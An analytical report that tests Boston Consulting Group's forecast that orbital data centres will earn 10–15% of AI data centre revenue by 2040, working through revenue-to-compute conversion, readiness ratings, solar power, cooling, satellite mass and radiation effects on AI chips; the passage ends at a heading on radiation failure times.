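# Boston Consulting Group's forecast that one in eight AI workloads will run in space by 2040

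## What the forecast says and how to read it

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites that carry AI chips, compute in orbit and send the results to the ground. Solar panels power the chips, and radiators shed their heat into space. The idea attracts interest because data centres on the ground need a lot of electricity and often face local opposition. Wood Mackenzie (2026), an energy consultancy, puts the world's data centre electricity demand at 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, about half of what Japan generates, and expects it to reach 3,700 TWh by 2040. Satellites could take some of that load off the grid by using near-continuous sunlight, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a paper from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia.

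In June 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast that orbital data centres would become technically feasible within five to ten years and could take up to 15% of the global AI data centre market by 2040. The press reported this as one in eight AI workloads running in space. BCG expects computing in orbit to still cost about 1.5 times as much as on the ground a decade from now, and its forecast relies on customers who have other reasons to pay for it.

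### The basic concepts

AI work divides into training and inference. Training creates an AI model and runs across many closely connected chips. Inference runs the trained model to answer requests. Some inference is urgent, such as a chatbot's reply. Other inference is latency-tolerant, meaning the user can wait for the result, such as overnight processing of documents. BCG's forecast relies mostly on latency-tolerant inference, and BCG expects training to stay on the ground.

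Nearly all the proposed computing satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the Earth. A satellite there typically spends about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, a near-polar orbit that follows the line between day and night, is in sunlight almost all the time.

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, so one gigawatt (1 GW) of compute is AI hardware that draws one gigawatt. In orbit, that means 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts (kW) each. Launch companies charge by weight, so launch cost depends on mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite launched for each kilowatt delivered to the chips. BCG estimates that launching 1 GW would cost roughly $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram. That implies a total mass of about 20 million kilograms, which is 20 kg per kilowatt,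 or two tonnes for each 100 kW satellite.

BCG measures total cost of ownership, which is everything an operator spends to build, run and replace a facility, here over 20 years. The cost premium is the cost of orbital computing divided by the cost of the same computing on the ground, so a premium of 1.5x means orbital computing costs 50% more. One input to the premium is the failure rate, which BCG defines as the share of satellites in a deployment that fail and need replacing, and which it initially sets at 30%.

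### The white paper and the article

BCG has made the forecast twice, in slightly different words. The first version was in a white paper that Computer Weekly covered on 24 June 2026 in *Cost the major barrier in AI's race to space*. BCG gave the five-to-ten-year estimate there, along with the share of "up to 15%". It described satellites of 100 to 150 kW weighing about two tonnes, compared with 20 to 39 kW for current ones. Graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) would account for up to 55% of the spending, and launch for around 22%. Anything that needs a response in under 50 milliseconds would stay on Earth. Overall, BCG expected orbit to serve a "meaningful but bounded share of the market".

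*Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), an article by four BCG partners that BCG published on 27 August, covers the same subject. Its "most likely scenario" gives orbit 10% to 15% of the global AI data centre market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion in annual revenue. The article also rates the readiness of six technologies and shows how the cost premium changes with launch cost, satellite weight and failure rate.

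The change from "up to 15%" to "10% to 15%" matters because it adds a floor. If satellites had 2% of the market in 2040, BCG could still say it had been right under the first wording, but not under the August one. That makes the August wording the version worth judging, though even there BCG hedges, writing that suitable workloads "could enable" orbit to reach that share.

Elbert and colleagues use "technically feasible" to mean feasible at scale, with tens of thousands of satellites. Small orbital data centres exist already, if a processor on a single satellite counts as one. They also say explicitly that solving the technical problems would not make the business viable. Their estimate of five to ten years means 2031 to 2036. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a similar estimate. She told Giella (2026), in *Data centers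 in space*, that orbital facilities able to replace large ones on the ground would come in the mid-2030s. On either estimate, the industry would have between four and nine years to go from technical feasibility to a tenth or more of the world market by 2040.

### From a market share to "one in eight"

"One in eight" almost certainly comes from the midpoint of 10% and 15%, which is 12.5%, or exactly one eighth. However, Computer Weekly attached the phrase to "up to 15%", which is nearer one in seven. It is unclear from the report whether BCG or the journalist did the conversion. The phrase does not appear in the August article.

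The word "workloads" is the bigger problem, because BCG's range is a share of market revenue. If computing in orbit sells for more than computing on the ground, a given share of revenue represents a smaller share of computing.

Suppose the world buys 1,000 units of computing in 2040, and a unit sells for $1 on the ground and $1.50 in orbit, in line with BCG's expected cost premium. If satellites supply 87 units, they earn about $130, and the other 913 units earn $913. Satellites then earn 12.5% of the roughly $1,043 total, or one dollar in eight, while doing 8.7% of the computing, or roughly one unit in eleven or twelve.

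The general formula is

c = s / (s + p(1 − s))

where s is orbit's share of revenue, p is the orbital price divided by the ground price, and c is orbit's share of the computing. The table applies it to BCG's range.

| Orbital price relative to ground | Computing share if revenue share is 10% | If 12.5% | If 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0x | 10.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| 1.2x | 8.5% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| 1.5x | 6.9% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
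| 1.8x | 5.8% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| 2.5x | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.6% |

If customers pay 1.5 times as much for computing in orbit as on the ground, the August forecast amounts to about 7% to 11% of the world's AI computing. To do one eighth of the computing at that price, orbital data centers would need 17.6% of the revenue, which is above the top of BCG's range.

This assumes that prices follow costs, and they may not. An operator with spare satellites might sell at a loss to fill them, which would push the computing share back up towards the revenue share. A government with secret data might pay three times the ground price, which would push the computing share down. BCG forecasts a cost premium of 1.5x but gives no price.

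Counting workloads is harder still, because a workload has no fixed size. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the next generation of AI agents could use 10,000 to 40,000 times as much computing per task as today's chatbots. A satellite fleet could run one in eight of the world's AI tasks but do very little of the total computing if those tasks were short translations. It could also do an eighth of the computing with a tiny fraction of the tasks. The "one in eight AI workloads" figure is therefore best disregarded, since BCG has published nothing that would let anyone check it in 2040. The revenue share can be tested if someone defines the market.

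### The market that the forecast implies

BCG's dollar figures imply a size for the whole market. If $240 billion is 10% of it, the total is $2.4 trillion a year. If $320 billion is 15%, the total is about $2.1 trillion. The two totals should match, and rounding probably explains why they don't. In a $2.2 trillion market, $240 billion is 10.9% and $320 billion is 14.5%, and BCG may have rounded those shares to the nearest five percentage points.

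Either figure is far more than companies now spend on AI infrastructure. Natixis' *Moonshot?*, an interview with one of the French bank's technology analysts, puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology platforms at around $400 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026. This gives only a sense of scale, because capital spending is not revenue. Wood Mackenzie expects the world to spend $9 trillion between 2026 and 2040 on about 395 GW of new data centre capacity on the ground, an average of $600 billion a year. BCG's implied market in 2040 is three and a half to four times as much, though that revenue would have to cover running and replacing equipment as well as building more, and leave a profit for investors.

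BCG estimates that a ground data centre costs $230 million to $300 million per megawatt over 20 years, or $11.5 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year. At those rates, its total of $2.1 to $2.4 trillion would pay for something like 140 to 210 GW of AI computing if nobody made a profit. Wood Mackenzie's forecast of 3,700 TWh for all data centres in 2040 is equivalent to a constant draw of about 420 GW, so BCG's total doesn't look inflated beside other forecasts of demand. If operators earn healthy margins, the total would pay for fewer gigawatts and might even be low.

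The $240 billion to $320 billion estimate depends as much on BCG's forecast of the total AI market as on orbit's share of it. If the market in 2040 is half as large as BCG assumes, orbital computing could reach the full 15% share and bring in only $160 billion.

Much of this arithmetic would be unnecessary if BCG had stated the share in units of power. In an earlier press release, *Middle East Emerging as a Key AI Data Center Nexus* (2025), BCG projected that data centres' power needs would grow from 86 GW in 2025 to 198 GW by 2030. The text of the August article gives no equivalent figure for 2040.

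### Six readiness ratings

The case for technical feasibility rests on technology readiness levels (TRLs), NASA's scale from 1 to 9 for how near a technology is to routine use. According to the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles at level 1, formulated a concept at level 2, and produced a proof of concept at level 3. A component works in the laboratory at level 4 and in a relevant environment at level 5. Level 6 requires a prototype in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space, and level 7 requires one that works in space.

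In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a technology reaches level 8, the second highest, when the final product in its final configuration has passed tests for the environment it will work in. It reaches level 9, the highest, once it has done its job on an actual mission.

BCG applied the scale to six constraints. The last column of the table converts its expected times into calendar years, counting from 2026.

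| Constraint | What BCG expects to ease it | TRL now | Expected time to TRL 9 | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch efficiency | Fully reusable, high-capacity rockets | 8 | 0 to 2 years | 2026–2028 |
| Battery life | Better lithium-ion cells, dawn-dusk orbits | 7 | 2 to 5 years | 2028–2031 |
| Radiation tolerance | Space-qualified chips, shielding | 7 | 2 to 5 years | 2028–2031 |
| Connectivity | Laser links, higher-frequency radio | 7 | 2 to 5 years | 2028–2031 |
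| Cooling | Lighter radiators, two-phase cooling loops | 6 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| In-orbit maintenance | Robotic servicing, longer-lived components | 4 to 5 | 10+ years | 2036 or later |

BCG writes that overcoming the six constraints will establish technical feasibility, and it expects feasibility at scale within five to ten years. But in the bottom row, it gives maintenance more than ten. These timelines are consistent only if operators can do without repairs and replace satellites that fail, as they do now. That is a reasonable plan, but it costs money and makes the failure rate one of the most important numbers in the forecast.

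The launch rating doesn't cover price, because a TRL measures only how mature a technology is. Existing rockets already put satellites into orbit, but BCG is counting on launch cost falling from about $1,500 per kilogram to perhaps $100, mainly through Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket. A rocket could fly a successful mission and reach level 9 while launches still cost $1,500 per kilogram, so "0 to 2 years" is a forecast about whether the rocket works, not about when the price will fall. With two-tonne satellites, launching 1 GW would cost $30 billion at the higher price and $2 billion at the lower one.

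A level 9 rating also does not carry over to a redesign. The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, in guidance adapted from a 1995 NASA white paper, gives the example of a new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle, which would start at whatever lower level suited it. The same should apply to each major change SpaceX makes to Starship on the way to lower costs.

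Finally, a technology can reach TRL 9 after one successful mission, but the forecast depends on tens of thousands of satellites. BCG acknowledges that no operator has fully built the capacity to mass-produce the satellite bodies, solar arrays and radiators. It treats the move from prototype to fleet as a separate technological challenge, which the TRL table does not cover.

### What BCG discloses, and its interest in the answer

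Elbert and colleagues disclose a fair amount of useful detail about cost. They give 20-year totals per megawatt for orbit and for the ground, the approximate shares of the orbital total spent on GPUs and on launch, and the variables they tested. They also report orbit's cost premium under several combinations of assumptions, including an optimistic one in which it falls to 1.1x.

BCG discloses much less about the share, the part that made the news. It has not published its full model, so outsiders cannot test how changing an assumption would affect the 10% to 15% figure. It also gives no probability in the text for its "most likely scenario". The most likely of three scenarios could have a probability of 90% or 34%, which would be very different forecasts.

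BCG also does not explain how it derived orbit's share of AI workloads in 2040. It estimates that latency-tolerant inference will make up 40% to 45% of the AI data centre market by 2030, but it does not say what fraction of customers for that inference would choose a satellite over a cheaper building on the ground. The whole forecast depends on that fraction.

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, is more open about its assumptions than BCG's forecast. An appendix on the cost of solar power in orbit and on Earth gives two scenarios for space, two baselines for the ground and a test of how much battery costs matter.

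BCG also sells advice to the industries concerned. Val Elbert, the first author, leads its worldwide technology, media and telecommunications practice. The article ends with recommendations for business leaders, investors and policymakers. Two of the other authors, Thibault Werlé and Marc Nasr, also worked on *AI Data Centers* (Werlé, Hamady and colleagues, 2025), a BCG white paper on the opportunity for such facilities in the Middle East. BCG has also published *Growth pathways in the future of satcom connectivity*, a strategy report on satellite communications. Altman Solon, a telecoms and technology consultancy that competes for the same business, published *Data Centers in Space* (2026) in June as well.

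BCG's commercial interest is a good reason to check its figures but not to dismiss them, since it is unclear which way that interest pushes the number. A forecast that orbit will never matter would give clients little reason to call, and advising owners of ground data centres to stop building would alarm the larger group of customers. A share of 10% to 15% suits a firm that advises both the space and data-centre industries. But BCG also says near the top of the article that orbit stays more expensive, which is unwelcome to anyone raising money for satellites.

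### The questions to answer, in order

This report tests the claim that orbital data centres will earn 10% to 15% of AI data centre revenue in 2040. If they charge 1.5 times as much as data centres on the ground, that means doing about 7% to 11% of the computing. The claim depends on a series of conditions all being met, so if an early one clearly fails, the later ones don't matter.

1. Can a satellite of about 100 kW power its chips and get rid of their heat at a weight worth launching?
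2. How long do the chips survive in orbit, how many satellites fail, and what does replacing them involve?
3. Which kinds of AI work can live with the data links between satellites and the ground?
4. Given those answers, how much more does computing in orbit cost than the same computing on the ground?
5. Who would pay the difference, and do they add up to a tenth of the market?
6. Could factories and rockets deliver enough satellites by 2040?
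7. Do the satellites and permits that exist so far, and the forecasts of people outside BCG, point to the same range?

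## Checking power, cooling and weight

A satellite that delivers 100 kW to its chips needs solar panels large enough to power them and radiators large enough to remove their heat. Physics limits how small both can be, and their size determines much of the satellite's weight.

### From sunlight to panel area

Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. Solar cells with 30% efficiency convert this to about 400 watts of electricity per square metre, the figure van Berkel (2026) uses in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. At that rate, 100 kW requires 250 m² of panel.

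Cells that good are expensive. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) put the gallium arsenide cells on the International Space Station's newest arrays at 30.7% efficiency and very roughly $50 to $100 per watt. They estimate that the silicon panels on SpaceX's third-generation Starlink internet satellites cost $10 to $30 per watt but yield only 239 W/m². SpaceX seems to have chosen similar panels for AI1, the first computing satellite in its planned Starmind constellation. Quartz (2026) reports that AI1's panels produce 250 W/m², so 100 kW would require 400 m² of them.

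The panels also have to produce more than the chips use. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works through the losses for a 1 MW satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit. Scaled down to 100 kW of computing, the steps are:

1. Pumps, radios, pointing and other equipment add 25%, so the satellite needs 125 kW.
2. Converters and wiring pass on 92% of what the panels produce, which raises the requirement to 136 kW.
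3. The satellite is in sunlight 95% of the time and has to store energy for the rest, which raises it to 144 kW.
4. Panels lose about 15% of their output over the mission, so new ones must produce 169 kW.

Turyshev's inputs imply about 300 W/m², so 169 kW requires 564 m², a little more than two tennis courts. That is over twice van Berkel's figure, and most of the difference comes from the equipment and losses between the panels and the chips.

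AI1's published figures have moved in the same direction. In June, SpaceX said the satellite would have 150 kW of panels for an average computing load of 120 kW, or 1.25 kW of panel for each kilowatt of computing, compared with Turyshev's 1.69. By October, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, was promising more than 250 kW of panels per satellite for an average load of 160 to 210 kW (Jin, 2026, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*). He said this was about 20% more than the Space Station generates. Solar power on this scale has therefore been working in orbit for years, though on a structure that cost far more than a data centre operator could pay.

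### Batteries and the choice of orbit

A satellite 600 km up circles the Earth in about 97 minutes. How long it spends in shadow depends on how its orbit is tilted towards the Sun. Turyshev uses a standard approximation:

shadow fraction = (1/π) × arccos( √(1 − (R/r)²) / cos β )

Here R is the Earth's radius, r is the distance from the Earth's centre to the satellite, and β is the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit. If β is zero, the satellite passes directly behind the Earth and spends 37% of each orbit, or about 35 minutes, in the dark.

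To keep 125 kW running for 35 minutes, a battery must deliver 74 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Existing spacecraft batteries hold 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh nearly 600 kg, assuming 80% of the charge is usable and 80% of the capacity is left at the end of the mission. That weight is optimistic, because the battery would go through about 27,000 cycles in five years, and deep discharges wear it out. Using only 30% of the charge each cycle raises the weight to about 1.5 tonnes. The panels must also grow from 564 m² to around 880 m², because they have to recharge the battery while running the chips.

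Elbert and colleagues write that AI work in ordinary low orbits would need five to ten times the battery capacity that today's space-grade cells provide. They don't show where the multiple comes from. It may reflect the size of BCG's satellites, which would draw several times as much power as current ones and so need several times the stored energy to get through the same period in Earth's shadow. If so, existing cells could store enough energy, but they would account for between a quarter and three quarters of the weight of BCG's two-tonne satellite.

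A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. The plane of the orbit faces the Sun, so β is large, and at 600 km a satellite stops passing through the Earth's shadow once β exceeds 66°. The Earth's tilt still brings β down to about 59° around one solstice, when the formula gives eclipses of up to 21 minutes. Running at full power through the longest of them would take a battery of about a third of a tonne. An operator doing latency-tolerant work could slow the chips during eclipses and carry a much smaller battery. Turyshev includes the extra panel area needed for these eclipses but no battery weight, so the total is slightly too low.

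BCG also hopes for lithium-ion batteries with five times the present capacity. Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit don't need them, so a lack of better batteries is unlikely to keep the forecast from coming true.

### How a satellite loses heat

Nearly all the electricity a satellite uses turns into heat. On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips. Orbit has neither, so a satellite can lose heat only as infrared radiation (Pan, 2026, *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*). The cold of space, about −270°C, helps less than it sounds because a vacuum contains almost no matter to absorb heat by contact.

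The *Starmind* page on SpaceX's website lists superior cooling as an advantage of orbit, because the satellites need no chillers or cooling towers and so use much less electricity for cooling. That is fair with respect to electricity, but the satellites need very large radiators.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is a measure of how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1.

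Van Berkel applies the Stefan-Boltzmann law at 370 K (97°C), a temperature Musk has said GPUs are designed to operate at. A perfect surface at 370 K radiates 1,063 W/m², so radiating 100 kW takes 94 m² of surface. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so 47 m² of panel would be enough.

Turyshev gets 2,500 m² for 1 MW, or 250 m² for 100 kW, and Elbert and colleagues give roughly 400 m². All three figures fit the same law. The table starts from van Berkel's calculation and changes one assumption at a time.

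| Assumption changed | Net heat shed, W/m² | Surface for 100 kW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect surface at 97°C (van Berkel) | 1,063 | 94 m² |
| Radiator at 77°C instead | 851 | 118 m² |
| Emissivity of 0.9, and a view of space 15% obstructed | 651 | 154 m² |
| Radiator absorbs 150 W/m² from its surroundings | 501 | 200 m² |
| Pumps and other equipment add 25% more heat (Turyshev) | 501 | 250 m² |
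| Radiator at 48°C instead (matches BCG) | about 310 | 400 m² |

The radiator absorbs heat from sunlight, from the warm Earth below and from the satellite's own panels. Turning it edge-on to the Sun reduces the heat it absorbs. Raising its temperature has a stronger effect on cooling because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator 10% hotter in kelvin sheds 46% more heat.

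The last row is a reconstruction, because BCG states neither a temperature nor the number of radiating faces. But 48°C is plausible. According to Gaalema and colleagues, Nvidia publishes the performance of its Rubin chips for coolant at 45°C, and NVIDIA (2026) says the first Starmind satellite will be based on a Rubin system. BCG's 400 m² is about the area needed if one face radiates at close to that coolant temperature. If both faces have a clear view of space, the panel can be half that size.

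The figure is much worse for the Space Station. Its external cooling system sheds about 70 kW through 422 m² of radiator, according to Tom's Hardware, which works out at around 600 m² for 100 kW. The Station runs its radiators much colder than a computing satellite would, so it is a poor guide to the area needed, but it better illustrates how heavy radiators can be. Pan puts the Station's at about 7 tonnes, or 100 kg per kilowatt of heat.

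### BCG's improvements and SpaceX's radiator

BCG expects lightweight radiators to reduce the area by up to 30% and two-phase cooling loops to reduce it by an additional 40%. Applied one after the other, the full reductions would bring 400 m² down to 280 m² and then 168 m². If both percentages refer to the original area, the result would be 120 m².

A radiator's area depends on its temperature, emissivity and exposure, so a lighter material doesn't shrink it by itself. A two-phase loop can shrink it by letting it run nearly as hot as the chips allow. The coolant boils at the chips and condenses in the radiator, which moves a lot of heat with little drop in temperature. With Turyshev's other assumptions, 168 m² would suffice at 58°C if both faces radiated, or at 106°C if only one did. BCG's improved radiator is therefore close to what an ordinary two-sided panel could achieve in theory.

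AI1's radiator looks even smaller. In July, Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* reported 110 m² of liquid radiators for a load averaging 120 kW and peaking at 150 kW. That is 92 m² per 100 kW of average load, less than a quarter of BCG's figure. Elbert and colleagues take this as a sign that cooling technology may be maturing faster than expected.

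The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which 110 m² of panel would have to run. The table assumes that both faces radiate with an emissivity of 0.9. One column also assumes that the radiator has a perfect view of space and absorbs no heat, while the other uses Turyshev's allowances for an imperfect view and absorbed heat.

| Heat to shed | Radiator temperature, ideal surroundings | With Turyshev's allowances |
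|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (average computing load in July) | 48°C | 83°C |
| 150 kW (peak computing load in July) | 67°C | 99°C |
| 160 kW (low end of October's average) | 72°C | 104°C |
| 210 kW (high end of October's average) | 97°C | 126°C |
| 250 kW (October's peak) | 113°C | 142°C |

A chip is always hotter than the radiator that cools it. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip needs coolant no hotter than about 60°C to run at full speed without exceeding Nvidia's limit of 105°C. They suggest that a better cooling system might allow a radiator at 80°C, though it would probably be heavier and more complicated.

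So the 110 m² radiator is credible for the 120 kW load that SpaceX first published with it, if both faces have a good view of space. It looks too small for an average of 210 kW. Short peaks matter less, since the coolant and structure can absorb some heat for a few minutes. Jin's report mentions liquid radiators on the more powerful version but gives no new area. Unless SpaceX enlarges the radiators, the chips will have to run hotter than today's chips can.

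Musk has proposed running chips hotter so that the radiator can be smaller and lighter. Raising their temperature by 20% in kelvin would roughly halve the radiator, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature and 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. Pan objects that this means another 50 to 70°C, which current chips would not survive, and that leakage currents and error rates climb exponentially with temperature. Even at temperatures chips can survive, hotter ones do less work with each kilowatt. Extrapolating from Nvidia's published figures, Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin-type chip uses 0.213 joules per token (the small unit of text that a language model produces) with coolant at 45°C, and 0.274 joules at 60°C.

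The 110 m² figure is weaker evidence of technical progress than BCG suggests. Using both faces accounts for a factor of two, and a higher temperature or less absorbed heat could account for the rest. SpaceX still has to show that it can unfold 110 m² of liquid-filled panel in orbit and keep it working when debris punctures it. The company plans to fly the first prototypes in early 2027.

### How much the satellite weighs

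Published estimates of mass per kilowatt differ by a factor of more than six.

| Estimate | kg per kW | Weight per 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues, integrated panels | 9 | 0.9 t |
| Musk, October 2025 | 10 | 1.0 t |
| BCG, after an expected 50% weight cut | 10 | 1.0 t |
| SpaceX, AI1 | 14 | 1.4 t |
| BCG, implied by current launch cost | 20 | 2.0 t |
| Turyshev | 34–59 | 3.4–5.9 t |

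Musk's figure comes from a remark, quoted by van Berkel, that satellites could provide 100 kW of computing per ton. AI1's specification is 70 kW per ton. If that specification refers to the satellite's original peak of 150 kW, AI1 weighs about 2.1 tonnes and needs 18 kg of satellite for each kilowatt of average computing, which would be close to BCG's current figure.

BCG's 20 kg per kilowatt also matches van Berkel's estimate for a third-generation Starlink satellite, which has a mass of 2,000 kg and 250 m² of panels. Those panels would produce 100 kW at 400 W/m², but only 60 kW at the 239 W/m² that Gaalema and colleagues estimate, which would raise the mass to 33 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel noticed that the radiators in pictures of an earlier Starlink model look two to three times too small for the power he had calculated. He suggested that overestimated solar efficiency could explain part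 of the mismatch, which favours the lower output.

Turyshev estimates the mass by adding up components. In a 1 MW satellite, the solar panels weigh 16.9 kg and the radiators 12.5 kg for each kilowatt of computing, so those two alone exceed BCG's total. Structure, propulsion, electronics, shielding and the housing for the chips add between 5 and 30 kg per kilowatt. In a 100 kW satellite, these other items add between 7 and 40 kg per kilowatt, because some fixed items are spread over less power. An illustrative cluster of twenty 100 kW satellites, with four more to handle communications, averages 49 kg per kilowatt.

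Three inputs explain most of the gap between Turyshev's estimate and the lower ones. The first is the solar panels, which produce 100 watts per kilogram in Turyshev's example, within a range of 30 to 165 for existing spacecraft. The second is the radiator, which weighs 5 kg per square metre, within a range of 2 to 10, and the calculation counts one radiating face. The third is the weight of everything else on the satellite. The next table shows the results of changing these inputs in Turyshev's formula.

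| Component, kg per kW | Turyshev's example | Best existing panels, two-sided radiator | Ultralight panels and radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 (100 W/kg) | 10.3 (165 W/kg) | 3.3 (506 W/kg) |
| Radiator | 12.5 (one face, 5 kg/m²) | 6.2 (two faces, 5 kg/m²) | 2.5 (two faces, 2 kg/m²) |
| Everything else | 5–30 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 34–59 | about 24 | about 13 |

BCG's 20 kg is slightly below the total in the middle column, which already assumes the best panels in Turyshev's survey and the lowest figure for everything else. This is optimistic for a satellite built today, but not absurd.

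The right-hand column uses the 506 watts per kilogram that Gaalema and colleagues expect from very thin cells on a flexible backing, about eight times the figure for the Space Station's newest arrays. With those cells, the total is still 13 kg, but BCG's cost premium of 1.5x depends on halving satellite weight to about 10 kg.

The computers may be the hardest part of that. Pan puts 1 MW of cutting-edge AI racks at around 10 tonnes, or 10 kg per kilowatt, so launching standard racks would use up Musk's whole allowance before any solar panels are added. The 7 kg for everything else in the table includes only 3 kg for packaging the chips and carrying heat away from them. Much of a ground rack is steel frame, casing and cabling that a satellite builder can leave out, so 3 kg may be achievable.

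### Combining the panels, chips and radiator

Gaalema and colleagues propose to save weight by merging the three main structures into one thin panel, with solar cells on the sunny side, chips in the middle and a radiator on the shaded side. Each panel is about 1.7 m square and supplies 1 kW to its own small computing module. A satellite would carry about 16,000 panels, unrolled into a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long. It would weigh 150 tonnes, within the planned capacity of a single Starship.

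If a radiator sits behind a solar panel, heat has to travel from the chips to the panel's far edges. This is the usual objection to the design, and Pan argues that it calls for thick, heavy metal. Spreading the chips out shortens the distance to less than a metre, and a vapour chamber carries the heat that far without pumps. The chamber is a flat sealed space containing a little water, which evaporates next to the chips, condenses on the cooler parts of the panel and returns through a wick. A vacuum gap between the solar cells and the chamber keeps most of the cells' heat out.

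The radiator has only one useful face, but it is as large as the solar array, so it can run cool. At 35°C it sheds 460 W/m². That covers 367 W/m² from the chips, 80 W/m² leaking through from the solar cells and 12 W/m² from the Earth. The chips would run at about 41°C instead of the 85 to 90°C that Gaalema and colleagues estimate for liquid-cooled chips on the ground. They estimate that running this cool reduces the energy per token by a quarter compared with a conventional satellite whose radiator runs at 60°C.

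The weight saving comes from using the radiator as the frame for the solar cells. Each square metre of panel weighs 3.15 kg, made up of 2.40 kg of radiator and structure, 0.52 kg of solar cells and wiring, and 0.23 kg of computing hardware. Including the central hub, the total is about 9 kg per kilowatt.

The computing hardware is the least convincing item. Its estimated weight is roughly 0.6 kg per kilowatt, about a sixteenth of Pan's figure for existing racks. That would require custom chips, thinned and mounted directly on the panel, and Gaalema and colleagues say their design assumes custom versions of every component. If the hardware weighed 3 kg per kilowatt instead, the total would be 11 to 12 kg, still well below BCG's current figure.

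The design exists only on paper and poses some engineering difficulties. The vapour chambers have to survive the change from air pressure to vacuum during launch, so the proposal adds a relief valve and a helium filling to every panel. Gas-filled tubes then have to unroll a structure more than 2 km long. Sophia Space, a start-up, is developing smaller tiles on the same principle, which could test the idea sooner. For now, integrated panels suggest that 10 kg per kilowatt is physically possible, but they are weak evidence that tens of thousands of satellites will achieve it by the mid-2030s.

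## Checking radiation damage, failures and replacement

BCG writes that radiation in low Earth orbit can make unprotected electronics fail within 30 to 50 days. It also says that today's satellites typically last five to seven years, so the meaning of the first figure depends on how BCG defines "unprotected" and "fail".

### How radiation harms a chip

Most of the radiation that reaches a shielded chip in low Earth orbit is fast protons and cosmic rays from outside the solar system. Some of the damage is gradual, because passing particles leave charge in the chip's insulating layers that builds up over the years until the chip degrades. Engineers measure the accumulated dose of absorbed radiation in rad.

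A single particle can also cause harm immediately if it leaves enough charge along its path to flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation. Most of these single-event effects are temporary, but some let through a current that destroys the part. According to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, high clock speeds and low voltages make AI chips particularly sensitive. A fault in a shared unit, such as the scheduler that assigns work, can also spread to many processing units.

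### Google's proton-beam test

Google has tested its Trillium TPU (tensor processing unit, the company's own type of AI chip) under radiation, together with the server that controls it. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes putting a working system in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The protons passed through about 1 mm of aluminium, a heatsink and the circuit board before reaching the chip, which was running memory tests, heavy calculations and a transformer, the kind of model behind most chatbots.

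Google estimates that a chip in its proposed dawn-dusk orbit, with shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. In testing, the high-bandwidth memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. It began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, 2.7 times the five-year total. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested.

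The table converts Google's results into time in orbit at 150 rad a year.

| Result in the beam | Dose | Equivalent time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the chip's output | one per 14 to 20 rad | 35 to 49 days |
| Memory error that error correction could not fix | one per 44 rad | 3.5 months |
| Crash from the server's memory | one per 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Crash from the server's processor | one per 450 rad | 3 years |
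| Crash from the TPU | one per 5,000 rad | 33 years |
| First irregularities in the TPU's memory from accumulated dose | 2,000 rad | 13 years |
| End of the test, with no permanent failure from accumulated dose | 15,000 rad | 100 years |

The TPU rates are per chip, so a satellite with 100 chips of 1 kW each would have two or three silent errors and about one uncorrectable memory error a day. Google thinks this is probably acceptable for inference, since a chip answering one request per second would get about one in three million wrong. Google says the effect on training needs more study, but BCG expects training to stay on the ground anyway.

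Google's test was limited to protons. Cosmic rays also include heavier particles, which are rarer but leave more charge behind. The 15,000 rad result comes from only one chip.

Shielding matters even more. Turyshev estimates a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years in a dawn-dusk orbit behind only a few millimetres of aluminium. At that rate, Google's memory would reach 2,000 rad in two years.

Aluminium 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square metre. A box around the computers with 4 m² of surface would therefore weigh 108 kg, or about 1 kg per kilowatt for a 100 kW satellite. That is acceptable, though it is a tenth of the 10 kg per kilowatt that BCG hopes to reach. The integrated panels that Gaalema and colleagues propose would be harder to shield, because each of the 16,000 computing modules would need its own cover.

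### Where "30 to 50 days" might come from

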